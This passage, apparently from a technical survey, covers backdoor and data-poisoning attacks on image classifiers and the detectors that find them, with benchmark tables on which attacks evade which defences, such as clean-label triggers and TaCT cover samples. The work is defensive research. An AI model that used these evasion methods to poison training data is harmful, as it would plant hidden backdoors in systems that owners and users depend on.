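All three attacks pass a label check because the labels are correct. They usually pass a visual check too, although the overlays that Shafahi and colleagues used became noticeable at 50% opacity. Shafahi's team thought a reviewer who saw all the poisons side by side might become suspicious even at 30%. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels.

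STRIP and Neural Cleanse detected none of the triggerless attacks that Zhu and colleagues tried, which included feature collision and bullseye polytope. The patterns Neural Cleanse produced for the poisoned models resembled those it finds in unpoisoned ones. The researchers did not test gradient matching, but it should also evade both defences, because its target carries no trigger either.

### Clean-label backdoors

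An attacker who pastes a trigger on correctly labelled frogs faces a difficulty. The network can already recognise a frog by its shape and colour, so it has little reason to learn the trigger. Clean-label backdoors deal with this in several ways:

- The label-consistent attack adds noise that weakens the ordinary features of the class, which makes the trigger more useful to the network.
- SIG, the sinusoidal attack, adds a wave pattern to images of the target class.
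- Narcissus searches for a pattern that a substitute network already treats as strong evidence for the class. The attacker trains the substitute on public images plus examples of the target class, and doesn't need the victim's dataset.
- COMBAT trains a trigger generator and a substitute network in turn, adjusting each to the other.
- Wicked Oddities keeps an existing trigger but selects which images to poison, because some contribute much more to the attack than others.

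In Han and colleagues' benchmark, poisoning 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 10% of the target class, made the Narcissus trigger work on 91.2% of test images from other classes. Wicked Oddities succeeded 89.7% to 93.8% of the time when tested with a patch, a blended image and a wave pattern. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 94.5% and 95.2%.

In their CIFAR-10 tests, Yang and colleagues used 500 poisons each for the label-consistent attack and SIG, but 2,500 for COMBAT, half the target class. They left these three attacks out of their CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet tests because the triggers worked too rarely there. Class size probably contributes to this. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so a clean-label attacker who poisoned an entire class would control only 1% of the dataset.

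These attacks pass a label check, and most also pass a quick look at the images. The patch version of Wicked Oddities is an exception because the patch is visible. When the attacker uses the backdoor, the live image contains a trigger that an input filter could detect. The published tests of STRIP, one such filter, covered small patches and a translucent overlay, so they don't establish how well it would catch Narcissus or COMBAT. Its narrow margin on the overlay is a reason for caution about waves and other patterns that cover the whole picture. Trigger reconstruction has a similar problem, because Neural Cleanse is designed to find small masks and a wave across the whole picture has no small equivalent. Zhu and colleagues describe another method, GangSweep, that can reconstruct translucent and moving triggers.

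In the training set, the poisons share a class and a trigger, so their feature vectors may form a separate group. Activation clustering looks for this group by dividing each class in two and flagging the smaller part. In Han and colleagues' tests, it cut the success rate of Narcissus to 4.3%. It had almost no effect on the three versions of Wicked Oddities, which still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time. Their poisons may not form the small, distinct group that the method relies on.

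### Triggers that are not a fixed patch

WaNet warps every poisoned image slightly in the same way. The warp moves different content in each picture, so comparing pixels reveals no common patch. SSBA uses steganography, which hides information in images, to give each poisoned image its own faint trigger. BAAT's trigger is a semantic attribute, a recognisable property of the thing in the picture. For a hypothetical dog classifier, the trigger could be a particular coat colour, and the edited dog would still look ordinary.

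WaNet and SSBA use triggers that are hard to see, but both are dirty-label attacks, and the wrong labels make them much less stealthy. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, each attack added 2,500 poisons to a class of 5,000 images. If all the poisons came from other classes, a third of the images with the target label would be mislabelled. A reviewer who opened 20 of them would expect to find about seven obvious mistakes. BAAT passes this check because it is a clean-label attack.

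Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that it can paste on any image, so it is poorly suited to all three attacks. The evidence on input filters is indirect. It comes from PSBD, a detector for training images that works much like some input filters, switching off random parts of a network and measuring how much its prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, PSBD found 99% of the WaNet poisons while flagging 23% of the clean images, and all the SSBA poisons while flagging 14%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the attacks used a lower poisoning rate, it found 87% of the SSBA poisons but only 4% of the WaNet ones.

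These results are relevant to filters because dirty-label poisons, like the images an attacker later submits, have the trigger on a picture from outside the target class. PSBD found only 0.2% of the BAAT poisons on CIFAR-10, but that is weak evidence about live inputs. Those poisons already belonged to the target class, so the trigger and the rest of the picture supported the same answer.

A varied trigger can still have a common effect inside the network, because every poison has to lead to the same class. Yang and colleagues' method, SCR, found all the SSBA poisons and 99.9% of the WaNet poisons on CIFAR-10. In their example with BAAT, poisons and clean images overlapped in a plot of the original feature vectors, but separated much more clearly after SCR subtracted the part of each vector that clean reference images could explain.

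### Source-specific backdoors and cover samples

TaCT makes a trigger work only on images from a chosen source class. The attacker puts the trigger on source images and gives them the target label. The attacker also puts the trigger on images from other classes, called cover samples, and leaves their labels correct. To fit both groups, the network has to learn a rule that depends on the source class as well as the trigger.

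On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 poisons and 1,500 covers. If the covers came from neither the source class nor the target class, the chance that an image has the target label is

P(target label | trigger) = 1,000/2,500 = 40%

P(target label | trigger and source class) = 100%

The trigger alone is weak evidence for the target class, so the poisons are harder to separate by looking for the trigger's effect. Yang and colleagues also used covers in their WaNet tests, with twice as many covers as poisons. Some attacks built to defeat dataset cleaning, such as Adap-Blend, use covers too.

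Covers are harmless without the poisons, since the network learns from them that the trigger doesn't change the label. Removing the covers and leaving the poisons is dangerous, because every remaining image with the trigger would then have the target label, and a backdoor limited to one class could start to work on many.

TaCT's poisons have wrong labels, so a label check can find them. Filters that blend images are poorly suited to detecting them, because blending also disturbs the source-class features that the backdoor needs. STRIP appeared ineffective against this kind of trigger. PSBD doesn't blend images, and it found 98% of the TaCT poisons on CIFAR-10, but only 3% on CIFAR-100 and 9% on Tiny ImageNet. SCAn, a detector from the same 2021 paper as TaCT, didn't identify the poisoned class on any of the three datasets in Yang and colleagues' tests.

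The poisons still look like the source class in feature space, despite their target label. SCR found 99.8% of them on CIFAR-10, but it also flagged 5.94% of the clean images. That is about 2,900 images, more than half the original size of a class.

### Stealthy to people and stealthy to detectors

Detectors can miss a trigger that a person would notice at once, yet find a faint one easily. The next table gives the true positive rates that Yang and colleagues measured for four detectors on CIFAR-10. FLARE groups images by their activations in several layers. SPECTRE looks for outliers among the feature vectors of each class, and in these tests it had the advantage of being given the target class and the number of poisons. Confusion training, mentioned earlier, makes a network fit the poisons but not the clean images.

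| Attack | PSBD | FLARE | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 7% | 95% | 95% |
| Label-consistent | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SIG | 3% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| COMBAT | 14% | 0.2% | 38% | 91% |
| WaNet | 99% | 1% | 54% | 97% |
| SSBA | 100% | 0.9% | 80% | 98% |
| BAAT | 0.2% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| TaCT | 98% | 88% | 92% | 83% |

FLARE found every label-consistent poison but missed most of the poisons with a plain patch and a wrong label, which a person could see. PSBD did well against all the dirty-label attacks in the table and badly against three of the four clean-label ones. It also wrongly flagged 11% to 26% of the clean images. Confusion training had the most consistent results across the attacks, but it found none of the BAAT poisons on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, and different settings might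 have improved some of the results. Even so, one detector finding no poisons is weak evidence that a dataset has none.

The table below shows what each attack looks like, which checks it evades and what a defender can search for. Detection rates are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Visible sign | Defence evaded | Trace left in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Faint noise, sometimes a ghost of the target | Visual and label checks, STRIP, Neural Cleanse | Feature vector close to images of another class, at least in a network not trained on the poisons |
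| Bullseye polytope | Faint noise | Visual and label checks, STRIP, Neural Cleanse | A group of poisons surrounding the target in feature space |
| Gradient matching | Faint noise | Visual and label checks; no trigger for a filter or reconstruction to find | Activations shifted towards the target's class in many layers, not always clear in the last |
| Label-consistent | Noise and a trigger | Label check | A distinct group in feature space; three detectors found every poison |
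| SIG | Faint waves | Label check, PSBD | A shared pattern in feature space; SPECTRE found 99.8% |
| Narcissus | A faint pattern | Label check | A separate cluster within the class |
| COMBAT | A faint generated pattern | Label check, FLARE, PSBD, largely SPECTRE | A shared shift within the class; SCR found nearly all the poisons |
| Wicked Oddities | A patch, blended image or waves | Label check, activation clustering | Similarity to known poisons, which let SAGE reduce the ASR to 27–46% |
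| WaNet | Slightly bent shapes | Quick visual check, FLARE | Wrong labels and a shared shift in feature space |
| SSBA | Almost none | Search for a repeated pattern, FLARE | Wrong labels and a shared shift in feature space |
| BAAT | An ordinary-looking attribute | Visual and label checks, FLARE, PSBD | A shift that becomes clearer after subtracting clean reference features |
| TaCT | The same trigger on correctly and wrongly labelled images | STRIP, basic trigger reconstruction, SCAn | Wrong labels, and source-class features inside the target class |

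## Preparing trusted images and a model to inspect with

Some traces of poisoning appear only in a network that has trained on the poisoned images, and others only in one that hasn't. A defender therefore needs a suitable network before scoring any images. Several methods also need a set of clean images to compare with the suspect ones.

### Choosing and training the suspect model

A small network such as ResNet-18 can clean data meant for a much larger one because it only has to learn the attack, not perform well enough to deploy. A rule like "a yellow square means a speed limit" is simple, and a network that can learn the normal task can usually learn that too. Yang and colleagues let the defender choose the architecture and used ResNet-18 on all three of their benchmarks.

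The small network may fail to learn the attack and so show no trace of it. The defender can't test for this directly, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger or the target image. The risk is probably greater with triggerless poisons, which attackers often build for a particular network. A second suspect model of a different design would reduce the risk but require another training run.

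The defender should train the whole network, not only a new final layer as in transfer learning. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the target class poisoned. Retraining every layer left a clear boundary between poisons and clean images. When only the final layer was trainable, many clean images had losses as low as the poisons', which made the two groups hard to tell apart. Training the whole network is better even if the final product will use a frozen network, since the suspect model is only used for inspection.

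Detection methods usually read the layer just before the last, because the network has already combined the evidence for each class there. Yang and colleagues take the output of the last of ResNet-18's four main blocks. FLARE reads every hidden layer, because the depth at which poisoned images separate from clean ones varies between attacks. But reading more layers doesn't guarantee better detection, as FLARE's poor results on plain patches showed. It is sensible to start with the last block and save the earlier activations in case they are needed later, which takes storage but no further training.

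### Features learned without labels

A suspect model trained in the ordinary way has fitted the attacker's false labels, and this affects its features. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a linear model that scores class c as w_c·x. Suppose it classifies a clean image x of class s correctly by a margin of at least τ. It also fits, by the same margin, a poison made by adding a trigger Δ to x and changing the label to t. Then

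(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ

(w_t − w_s)·(x + Δ) ≥ τ

and adding the two lines gives

(w_t − w_s)·Δ ≥ 2τ

Even a faint trigger must shift the scores by at least twice the margin. This doesn't prove the same for deep networks, which aren't linear, but it illustrates how a false label can make a network give more weight to a small pattern than to the rest of the picture.

Their remedy is to learn the features without labels. They use SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains a network to give the copies similar feature vectors. For copies i and j of one image, the loss is

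−log [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/T)]

where z is a feature vector, T is a constant and the sum covers every other copy in the batch. A stop sign with a sticker still looks like a stop sign, so it should end up among the other stop signs, where its "speed limit" label is out of place. The cleaning has four steps:

1. Train ResNet-18 with SimCLR on the suspect images for 1,000 epochs.
2. Find each image's nearest neighbours in feature space, using half as many neighbours as there are images in a class. Keep the image if their most common label matches its own.
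3. If the neighbours of a rejected image agree strongly enough, give the image their label and put it back. Discard the other rejected images.
4. Train the final classifier on the result.

In a CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 patch poisons, the second step removed 96.8% of the poisons and 11% of the clean images. With the 32 remaining poisons, the attack still had a success rate of 68.9%. Relabelling reduced this to 4.2%, probably because relabelled poisons work like cover samples.

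The method also reduced the success rate of three other dirty-label attacks to between 2.6% and 4.2%. Activation clustering, which uses an ordinary suspect model, had no useful effect on two of them, a faint checkerboard and a warp. But the method lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points, and by almost three on a dataset with no poisons, so Wang and colleagues suggest first testing whether a dataset is poisoned. Patches designed to resemble the target class in a similar self-supervised network raised the attack success rate to between 9% and 33%.

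A later experiment isolates the effect of the features. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that changes labels and leaves every picture alone. They scored each CIFAR-10 image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label, then repeated the check with feature vectors from other networks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random poison scores higher than a random clean image, for which guessing gives 0.5. For an attack that makes dogs pass for cats, the results were:

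| Network supplying the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Suspect model, trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a ready-made network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the suspect model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last network isn't a defence, since a defender with correct labels has nothing to check. But it shows that the damage came from fitting false labels, rather than from a general weakness of label-trained features on this task.

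DINOv2 was also fast, processing the 50,000 images in 278 seconds, about 8% of the time needed to train the classifier. Dey and Islam then removed images whose features matched another class's average better than their own class's. This cut the success rate of an attack on trucks from 99.7% to 0.2%, but the dog attack still worked 24.3% of the time. Cats and dogs look alike, so a dog labeled "cat" stands out less.

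Features learned without labels are better for finding images with wrong labels, but they work poorly with methods that look for a separate group within a class. Within the target class, activation clustering scored an AUROC of 0.903 on the suspect model's features and 0.122, far worse than guessing, on DINOv2's, because only the suspect model had learned to respond to the trigger. The suspect model's features are therefore the better choice for finding clean-label backdoors, since the poisoned images' labels agree with their neighbours'.

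A ready-made network also has to suit the images. DINOv2's features correctly identify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images by their neighbours, but Dey and Islam did not test medical scans or satellite images. For an unusual collection, training a self-supervised network on the suspect images may be safer, though much slower.

### How many reference images, and from where

The safest reference images are ones the defender took and labelled. Qi and colleagues suggest using these, as well as data from a trustworthy source. New photographs should match the dataset in subject, resolution and cropping, or a detector may flag ordinary differences between the two collections as signs of poisoning.

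The number of trusted images needed depends on the method. A detector that examines the spatial frequencies in an image uses 100, and Neural Cleanse typically uses 1,000. Confusion training needs 250 to 2,000 for CIFAR-10, and SCR uses 30 per class. De-Pois by default requires 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Han and colleagues cite results in which its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank to 0.5%.

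When a method needs a fixed number of trusted images per class, the total grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class means 300 images for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Covering every class is still worthwhile. Han and colleagues' method discarded about 180 to 220 clean images when they drew their clean references evenly from the classes, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew them without regard to class.

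Picking references at random from the suspect dataset is risky even when few images are poisoned. Suppose a clean-label attacker has poisoned a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class, or 1% of the dataset. The chance that 30 random references from that class are all clean is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

On average, three of the 30 would be poisons.

### What a few poisons do to a reference set

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured the damage by mixing poisons into the trusted images of five defences.

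| Defence and its purpose | Poisons among trusted images | Result with none | Result with poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poisons found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD, identifies backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, repairs a model | 30 of 1,000 | ASR 18.8% | ASR 62.7% |
| I-BAU, repairs a model | 8 of 1,000 | ASR 12.6% | ASR 81.8% |
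| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | Accuracy 81.8% |

The table supports a narrower claim than the paper's abstract, which reports that all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% contamination. Only I-BAU's set was below 1%, while two were at exactly 1%, one at 3% and one at 20%. MW-Net's accuracy also stayed well above the 70.0% reached by training with no defence. Still, the frequency detector, the only one of the five that cleans datasets, became useless with one bad image in 100.

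Other cleaners may be less fragile, but SCR subtracts whatever the references can explain, so a reference carrying the trigger could help hide the shift that SCR is meant to detect.

### Checking images by hand

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether people could pick out clean images. They recruited 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies and prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack. Three annotators judged whether each image in a set was clean and matched its label, and no annotator saw more than one set.

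| What the attacker changed | Number of attacks | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% |

Annotators also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. At that rate, a set with 900 clean images and 100 poisons that change only the image would shrink to about 818 clean images and 86 poisons, so the poisoned share would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. The share would fall to about 1.3% for attacks that change both image and label, which is still above the level that broke three of the defences.

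CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of higher resolution to future work. The test also resembled routine screening. An expert who examines each reference image closely may catch more, but the work increases with every image.

### Sifting a clean set from poisoned data

Meta-Sift is for defenders who have no trusted source of images. It looks for only enough clean images to form a reference set. Choosing the images that look most typical of their class is unreliable. One method chose images close to a typical example reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images it chose for the "dog" class were poisoned.

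Meta-Sift instead relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images should predict poisons badly. It looks for a way to divide the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Each image i gets a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method tries to

maximise Σᵢ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ*, zᵢ), where θ* minimises Σᵢ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the image with its label, L is the loss and θ the model's weights. An image with vᵢ near 1 belongs to the training part, which should be the clean one. Solving this exactly would mean training a model for every possible division, so Meta-Sift approximates it:

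1. Train a classifier for one pass through the data, with every image weighted equally.
2. In a second pass, use a small extra network to set each image's weight from its loss. For each batch, make a trial update of the classifier, use the result to adjust the weighting network, then update the classifier properly with the new weights.
3. Repeat the process with different random seeds. The main tests used five pairs of networks, called Sifters.
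4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, let each Sifter weight a different altered version, and average the weights. Take the highest-weighted images from each class.

On CIFAR-10, this took about 100 seconds per Sifter and selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, under each of the twelve attacks that Zeng and colleagues tried. It did equally well on traffic signs, faces and ten-class subsets of ImageNet. With the selected images, I-BAU reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 10.7%, compared with 12.6% with known clean images and 96.6% with random picks from the poisoned data.

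The method assumes that poisons are a minority. It still worked when they made up 40%, but at 50% the selected sets contained poisons. It also can't supply a whole training set. Under Narcissus, its selection of traffic signs stayed highly precise only up to about 2,000 images, 5% of the dataset. Zeng and colleagues tried adding noise to the poisons to raise their weights, and none got into the top 1,000. But the noise also cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to below 10%, so that part of the test is weak evidence that the method can resist a capable attacker.

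Han and colleagues later used Meta-Sift's ranking for a different purpose, to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images as suspected poisons. In their CIFAR-10 tests of triggerless attacks, this removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisons on average, compared with about 10 expected from random deletion. After filtering, gradient matching with the largest pixel changes still succeeded in 60% of attempts.

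These results are consistent with the original ones, because a ranking can have only clean images at the top and still leave most poisons in the middle, well above the bottom 1,000. The original tests didn't include bullseye polytope or gradient matching, and we can't tell from the number of poisons at the bottom how many were at the top, so a defender worried about those attacks has less reason to trust a sifted set.

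### Working without trusted images

A defender with no trusted images has several options, each with its own cost.

| Option | What the defender gives up |
|---|---|
| Compare labels with neighbours, using features learned without labels | Clean-label backdoors pass; Wang and colleagues' filter also rejected 11% of clean images |
| Use a detector that needs no references, such as FLARE or SPECTRE | FLARE misses many attacks; SPECTRE had to delete 20% of every class to stop FLIP's truck attack |
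| Select references with Meta-Sift | No guarantee that the set is clean, especially against attacks outside its tests |
| Check a random sample by hand | Most clean-label poisons pass |

The last two options work well together. Meta-Sift can choose 300 candidates from CIFAR-10, and a person can check their labels in an afternoon. The person would catch most mislabelled images that Meta-Sift let through, while Meta-Sift offers some protection against the altered pictures that people miss. If the defender can photograph even a few examples of each class, those photographs are better still.

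## Scoring images by their position in feature space

Once the suspect model has produced a feature vector for every training image, the defender needs a rule for picking out suspicious images. Most of the rules below examine one class at a time, because the poisoned images in an ordinary backdoor attack all carry the same label. Newer detectors outperform those published between 2018 and 2023, but the older methods still matter because current detectors reuse parts of them and their failures explain the newer designs.

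### Activation clustering

A backdoored network can classify two images as "frog" for different reasons. In a real frog it detects the features of frogs. In a patched truck it detects the patch, along with the features of trucks. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the activations to differ even though the answer is the same. Their method needs no trusted images and has four steps:

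1. Train the suspect model and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image.
2. Take the images of one class and compress each list of activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when the lists are very long.
3. Divide the class into two clusters with an algorithm called k-means.
4. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned, then move on to the next class.

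In the third step, k-means looks for the two centres c₁ and c₂ that minimise

Σᵢ min(‖zᵢ − c₁‖², ‖zᵢ − c₂‖²)

where zᵢ is the compressed list for image i. Each image joins the cluster with the nearer centre.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains any poisons. The quickest test is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Classes with 15% poisons split 85:15, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 70:30. But a class of traffic signs with 30% poisons split 71:29, which is too close to 70:30 to tell apart from a clean class by size alone.

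Another test measures how well two clusters fit the data. Each image gets a silhouette score,

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. Clean classes averaged at most 0.11. Eight of the ten poisoned classes averaged 0.13 or more, but the other two scored 0.09 and 0.10.

The most reliable test is to remove a cluster, train a new model without it and use that model to classify the removed images. A model that has never learned the trigger classifies a patched truck as a truck, even if the training set labels it as something else. If the new model gives l of the removed images their training label and p of them the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 indicates poison. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The test should work badly on clean-label poisons,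 because the new model will usually give them the labels they already have.

When 10% of every class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the network's features placed 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels placed only 58.6% correctly.

Activation clustering did not repeat this success on photographs. The digit attack was all-to-all, meaning each poisoned digit was labeled as the next digit. When Hou and colleagues ran seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found at most 0.04% of the poisons. It found over 90% in six of eight attacks with a single target class, but none in the other two. It also flagged 7.3% of the images in a dataset with no poisons. Guo and colleagues note that a trigger as subtle as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10 may not separate the feature vectors well enough to cluster them.

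### Spectral signatures, worked by hand

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published in the same month, give each image a score instead of forcing the class into two clusters. They find the direction in which the class varies most and measure how far each image lies from the class average along it. Let hᵢ be the feature vector of image i, h̄ the average for its class, and v the direction of greatest variation, also called the top principal direction. The score is

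sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)²

The defender sets an upper limit ε on the number of poisons, removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from each class and retrains.

In a small example, a class has ten images, each with a feature vector of two numbers. Four clean images are at (0, 1), four more clean images are at (0, −1), and two poisoned images are at (5, 0).

The average is (1, 0). Subtracting it puts the clean images at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisons at (4, 0). The squared horizontal distances add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40, and the squared vertical distances to 8 × 1 = 8. The horizontal sum is larger, and the horizontal and vertical deviations are uncorrelated, so v is the horizontal direction. Each poison scores 4² = 16 and each clean image scores (−1)² = 1. A defender who allows for two poisons removes three images: both poisons and one clean image.

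If the poisons are at (1, 0) instead, the average becomes (0.2, 0). Subtracting it puts the clean images at (−0.2, 1) and (−0.2, −1), and the poisons at (0.8, 0). The horizontal total falls to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, while the vertical total is still 8, so the top direction becomes vertical. Each clean image now scores 1 and each poison scores 0. The defender removes three clean images and keeps both poisons, which raises the poisoned share of the class from 20% to 29%.

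| Position of the poisons | Horizontal total | Vertical total | Top direction | Poison score | Clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 40 | 8 | Horizontal | 16 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1.6 | 8 | Vertical | 0 | 1 |

For poisons at (a, 0), the horizontal total is 1.6a², which exceeds 8 only when a is greater than √5, or about 2.24. Below that distance, the natural variation among the clean images hides the poisons completely.

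The general case works in the same way. The covariance matrix of a class records how much its feature vectors vary in each direction. If ε now stands for the poisoned share of the class, and Δ for the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one, the covariance is

C = (1 − ε)C_clean + εC_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the trace of the poisoning, and it shrinks as the poisons become rarer or move closer to the clean images. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

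‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, this requires a gap of about 7.7σ. When the share is one in a hundred, it requires about 24.5σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the first worked example it would require a gap of nearly 5.5, and the method succeeded with a gap of 5.

The published tests used a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images with 250 or 500 mislabelled images added, and the trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L. In most runs, the removal step left at most a few poisoned images. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. The length of each feature vector and its position along a random direction both separated poisoned from clean images less well than the method did, and the method failed on raw pixels.

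The method removes images from every class because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. A defender who allows for 250 poisons on CIFAR-10 must delete 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. Accuracy in these tests stayed at about 92% to 93%. On CIFAR-100, a defender who allowed for 500 poisons would have to delete 750 images per class, but a clean class contains only 500.

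Researchers still use spectral signatures in larger systems. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies them in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It flags images whose projection on v is far above average, without squaring the projection. The sign of v is arbitrary, so a defender who skips the squaring must also work out whether the poisoned images have high or low projections.

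### SPECTRE and whitening

The second worked example failed because the clean images varied more vertically than the poisons shifted horizontally. Rescaling the directions can correct this. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, first estimate how the clean images vary, then divide this variation out, a step called whitening:

z = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂)

Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance of the clean images. After whitening, clean images vary about equally in every direction, so an unusual shift stands out even if it was small in the original units.

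A slight change to the example shows the effect. If two clean images are at each of (0.1, 1), (0.1, −1), (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), and the two poisons stay at (1, 0), spectral signatures still choose the vertical direction and miss the poisons. The clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1 horizontally and 1 vertically, so whitening multiplies every horizontal coordinate by ten. This moves the poisons to (10, 0) and the clean images to (±1, ±1). The total is now 168 horizontally and 8 vertically. Each poison scores 64, and the clean images score 1 or 9.

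The defender doesn't know which images are clean, so they have to estimate the clean images' covariance from the contaminated class. The ordinary covariance of all ten images would not work, because whitening with it would give the whole class, poisons included, the same variance in both directions, leaving no top direction to find. SPECTRE avoids this with robust estimation, a family of statistical methods that limit the influence of a minority of outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives constructed cases in which the filter fails to reduce the poisoned share of the data if either whitening or robust estimation is left out.

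SPECTRE also replaces the score based on the single direction v with a quantum entropy (QUE) score, zᵀQz, where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data are still unusually spread out. At one extreme setting, only the top direction counts, and the result is the spectral-signature score applied to whitened vectors. Other settings also account for a signal spread across several directions.

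The improvement depends on the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on poisoned training sets that had been compressed into a few synthetic images. Even when told which class to examine, SPECTRE did not separate the poisons in a test on CIFAR-10, and its results on other datasets were inconsistent. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, where SPECTRE was also given the number of poisons, it found an average of 86% of them on CIFAR-10 but only 66% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The smaller classes in those two datasets may have contributed, since a covariance is harder to estimate from fewer images.

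### SCAn and the other classes

Clustering and spectral methods work best when the trigger dominates the feature vector. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this dominance in *Demon in the Variant*, which introduced the source-specific attack TaCT. They poisoned a set of German traffic signs with 200 images, all from one class. The trigger then worked on 54.6% of images across all classes. When they pasted it on random pictures that belonged to no class, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

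TaCT's cover samples reduce this dominance. When 2% of the traffic-sign dataset was poisoned, covers making up 0.1% of the dataset limited the backdoor largely to its source class. The backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images from that class and 12.1% of those from other classes. In tests with more covers, the poisons mixed with the clean images in a two-dimensional plot of the target class, and activation clustering no longer separated them. Tang and colleagues argue that spectral signatures fail for the same reason, but they did not publish results for that method.

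Their detector, SCAn, looks at the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It assumes that the feature vector r of an image in class c is a sum,

r = μ_c + e

where μ_c represents the identity of the class and e the variation between its images. In face recognition, μ_c would represent a particular person, and e the pose, lighting or expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class, since anyone can smile or turn their head. A poisoned class breaks this pattern because it contains two identities, μ₁ for the clean images and μ₂ for the poisons.

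The detector works in three stages:

1. Use a clean reference set to estimate S_e, the covariance of the variation, and a second covariance that describes how identities differ between classes.
2. In each class of the suspect dataset, assign the images to two groups at random and estimate μ₁ and μ₂. Project every image on the direction S_e⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), move it to the group with the nearer average along that direction, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
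3. Test whether two identities explain the class much better than one. If so, report the class as poisoned and treat one of its groups as the poisons.

Multiplying by S_e⁻¹ has much the same purpose as whitening in SPECTRE, but S_e is estimated from clean images of many classes, so poisoned images in the suspect class can't distort it.

SCAn's weak point is its assumption that images vary in the same way within every class. This suits faces and traffic signs, but frogs differ from one another in ways that have little in common with how ships differ. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SCAn identified the poisoned class in only five of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. In those five it found at least 90% of the poisons and flagged almost no clean images. It had 30 reference images per class, or 0.6% of the training set, while Tang and colleagues used 1% to 10%. Too few references can't be the whole explanation,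 because 30 per class is 6% of CIFAR-100, and SCAn still failed in three of nine attacks on that dataset, including TaCT, which it was built to catch.

### Beatrix and activations that occur together

Two images can activate the same features to the same extent and still differ in where those features occur. Beatrix, a detector from 2023, uses Gram matrices to measure this. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, called a channel, for each pattern it has learned to detect. If F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, the Gram matrix has the entries

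G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

Suppose two channels each have four positions. In a clean image, the first channel's activations are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the second's are 0, 0, 1, 1. In a poisoned image, both channels' activations are 1, 1, 0, 0. Each channel has the same average in both images, but the Gram entry for the two channels is 0 in the clean image and 2 in the poisoned one, because only in the poisoned image are they active at the same positions. Beatrix compares statistics of this kind with those of trusted images from the same class and flags images that deviate too far.

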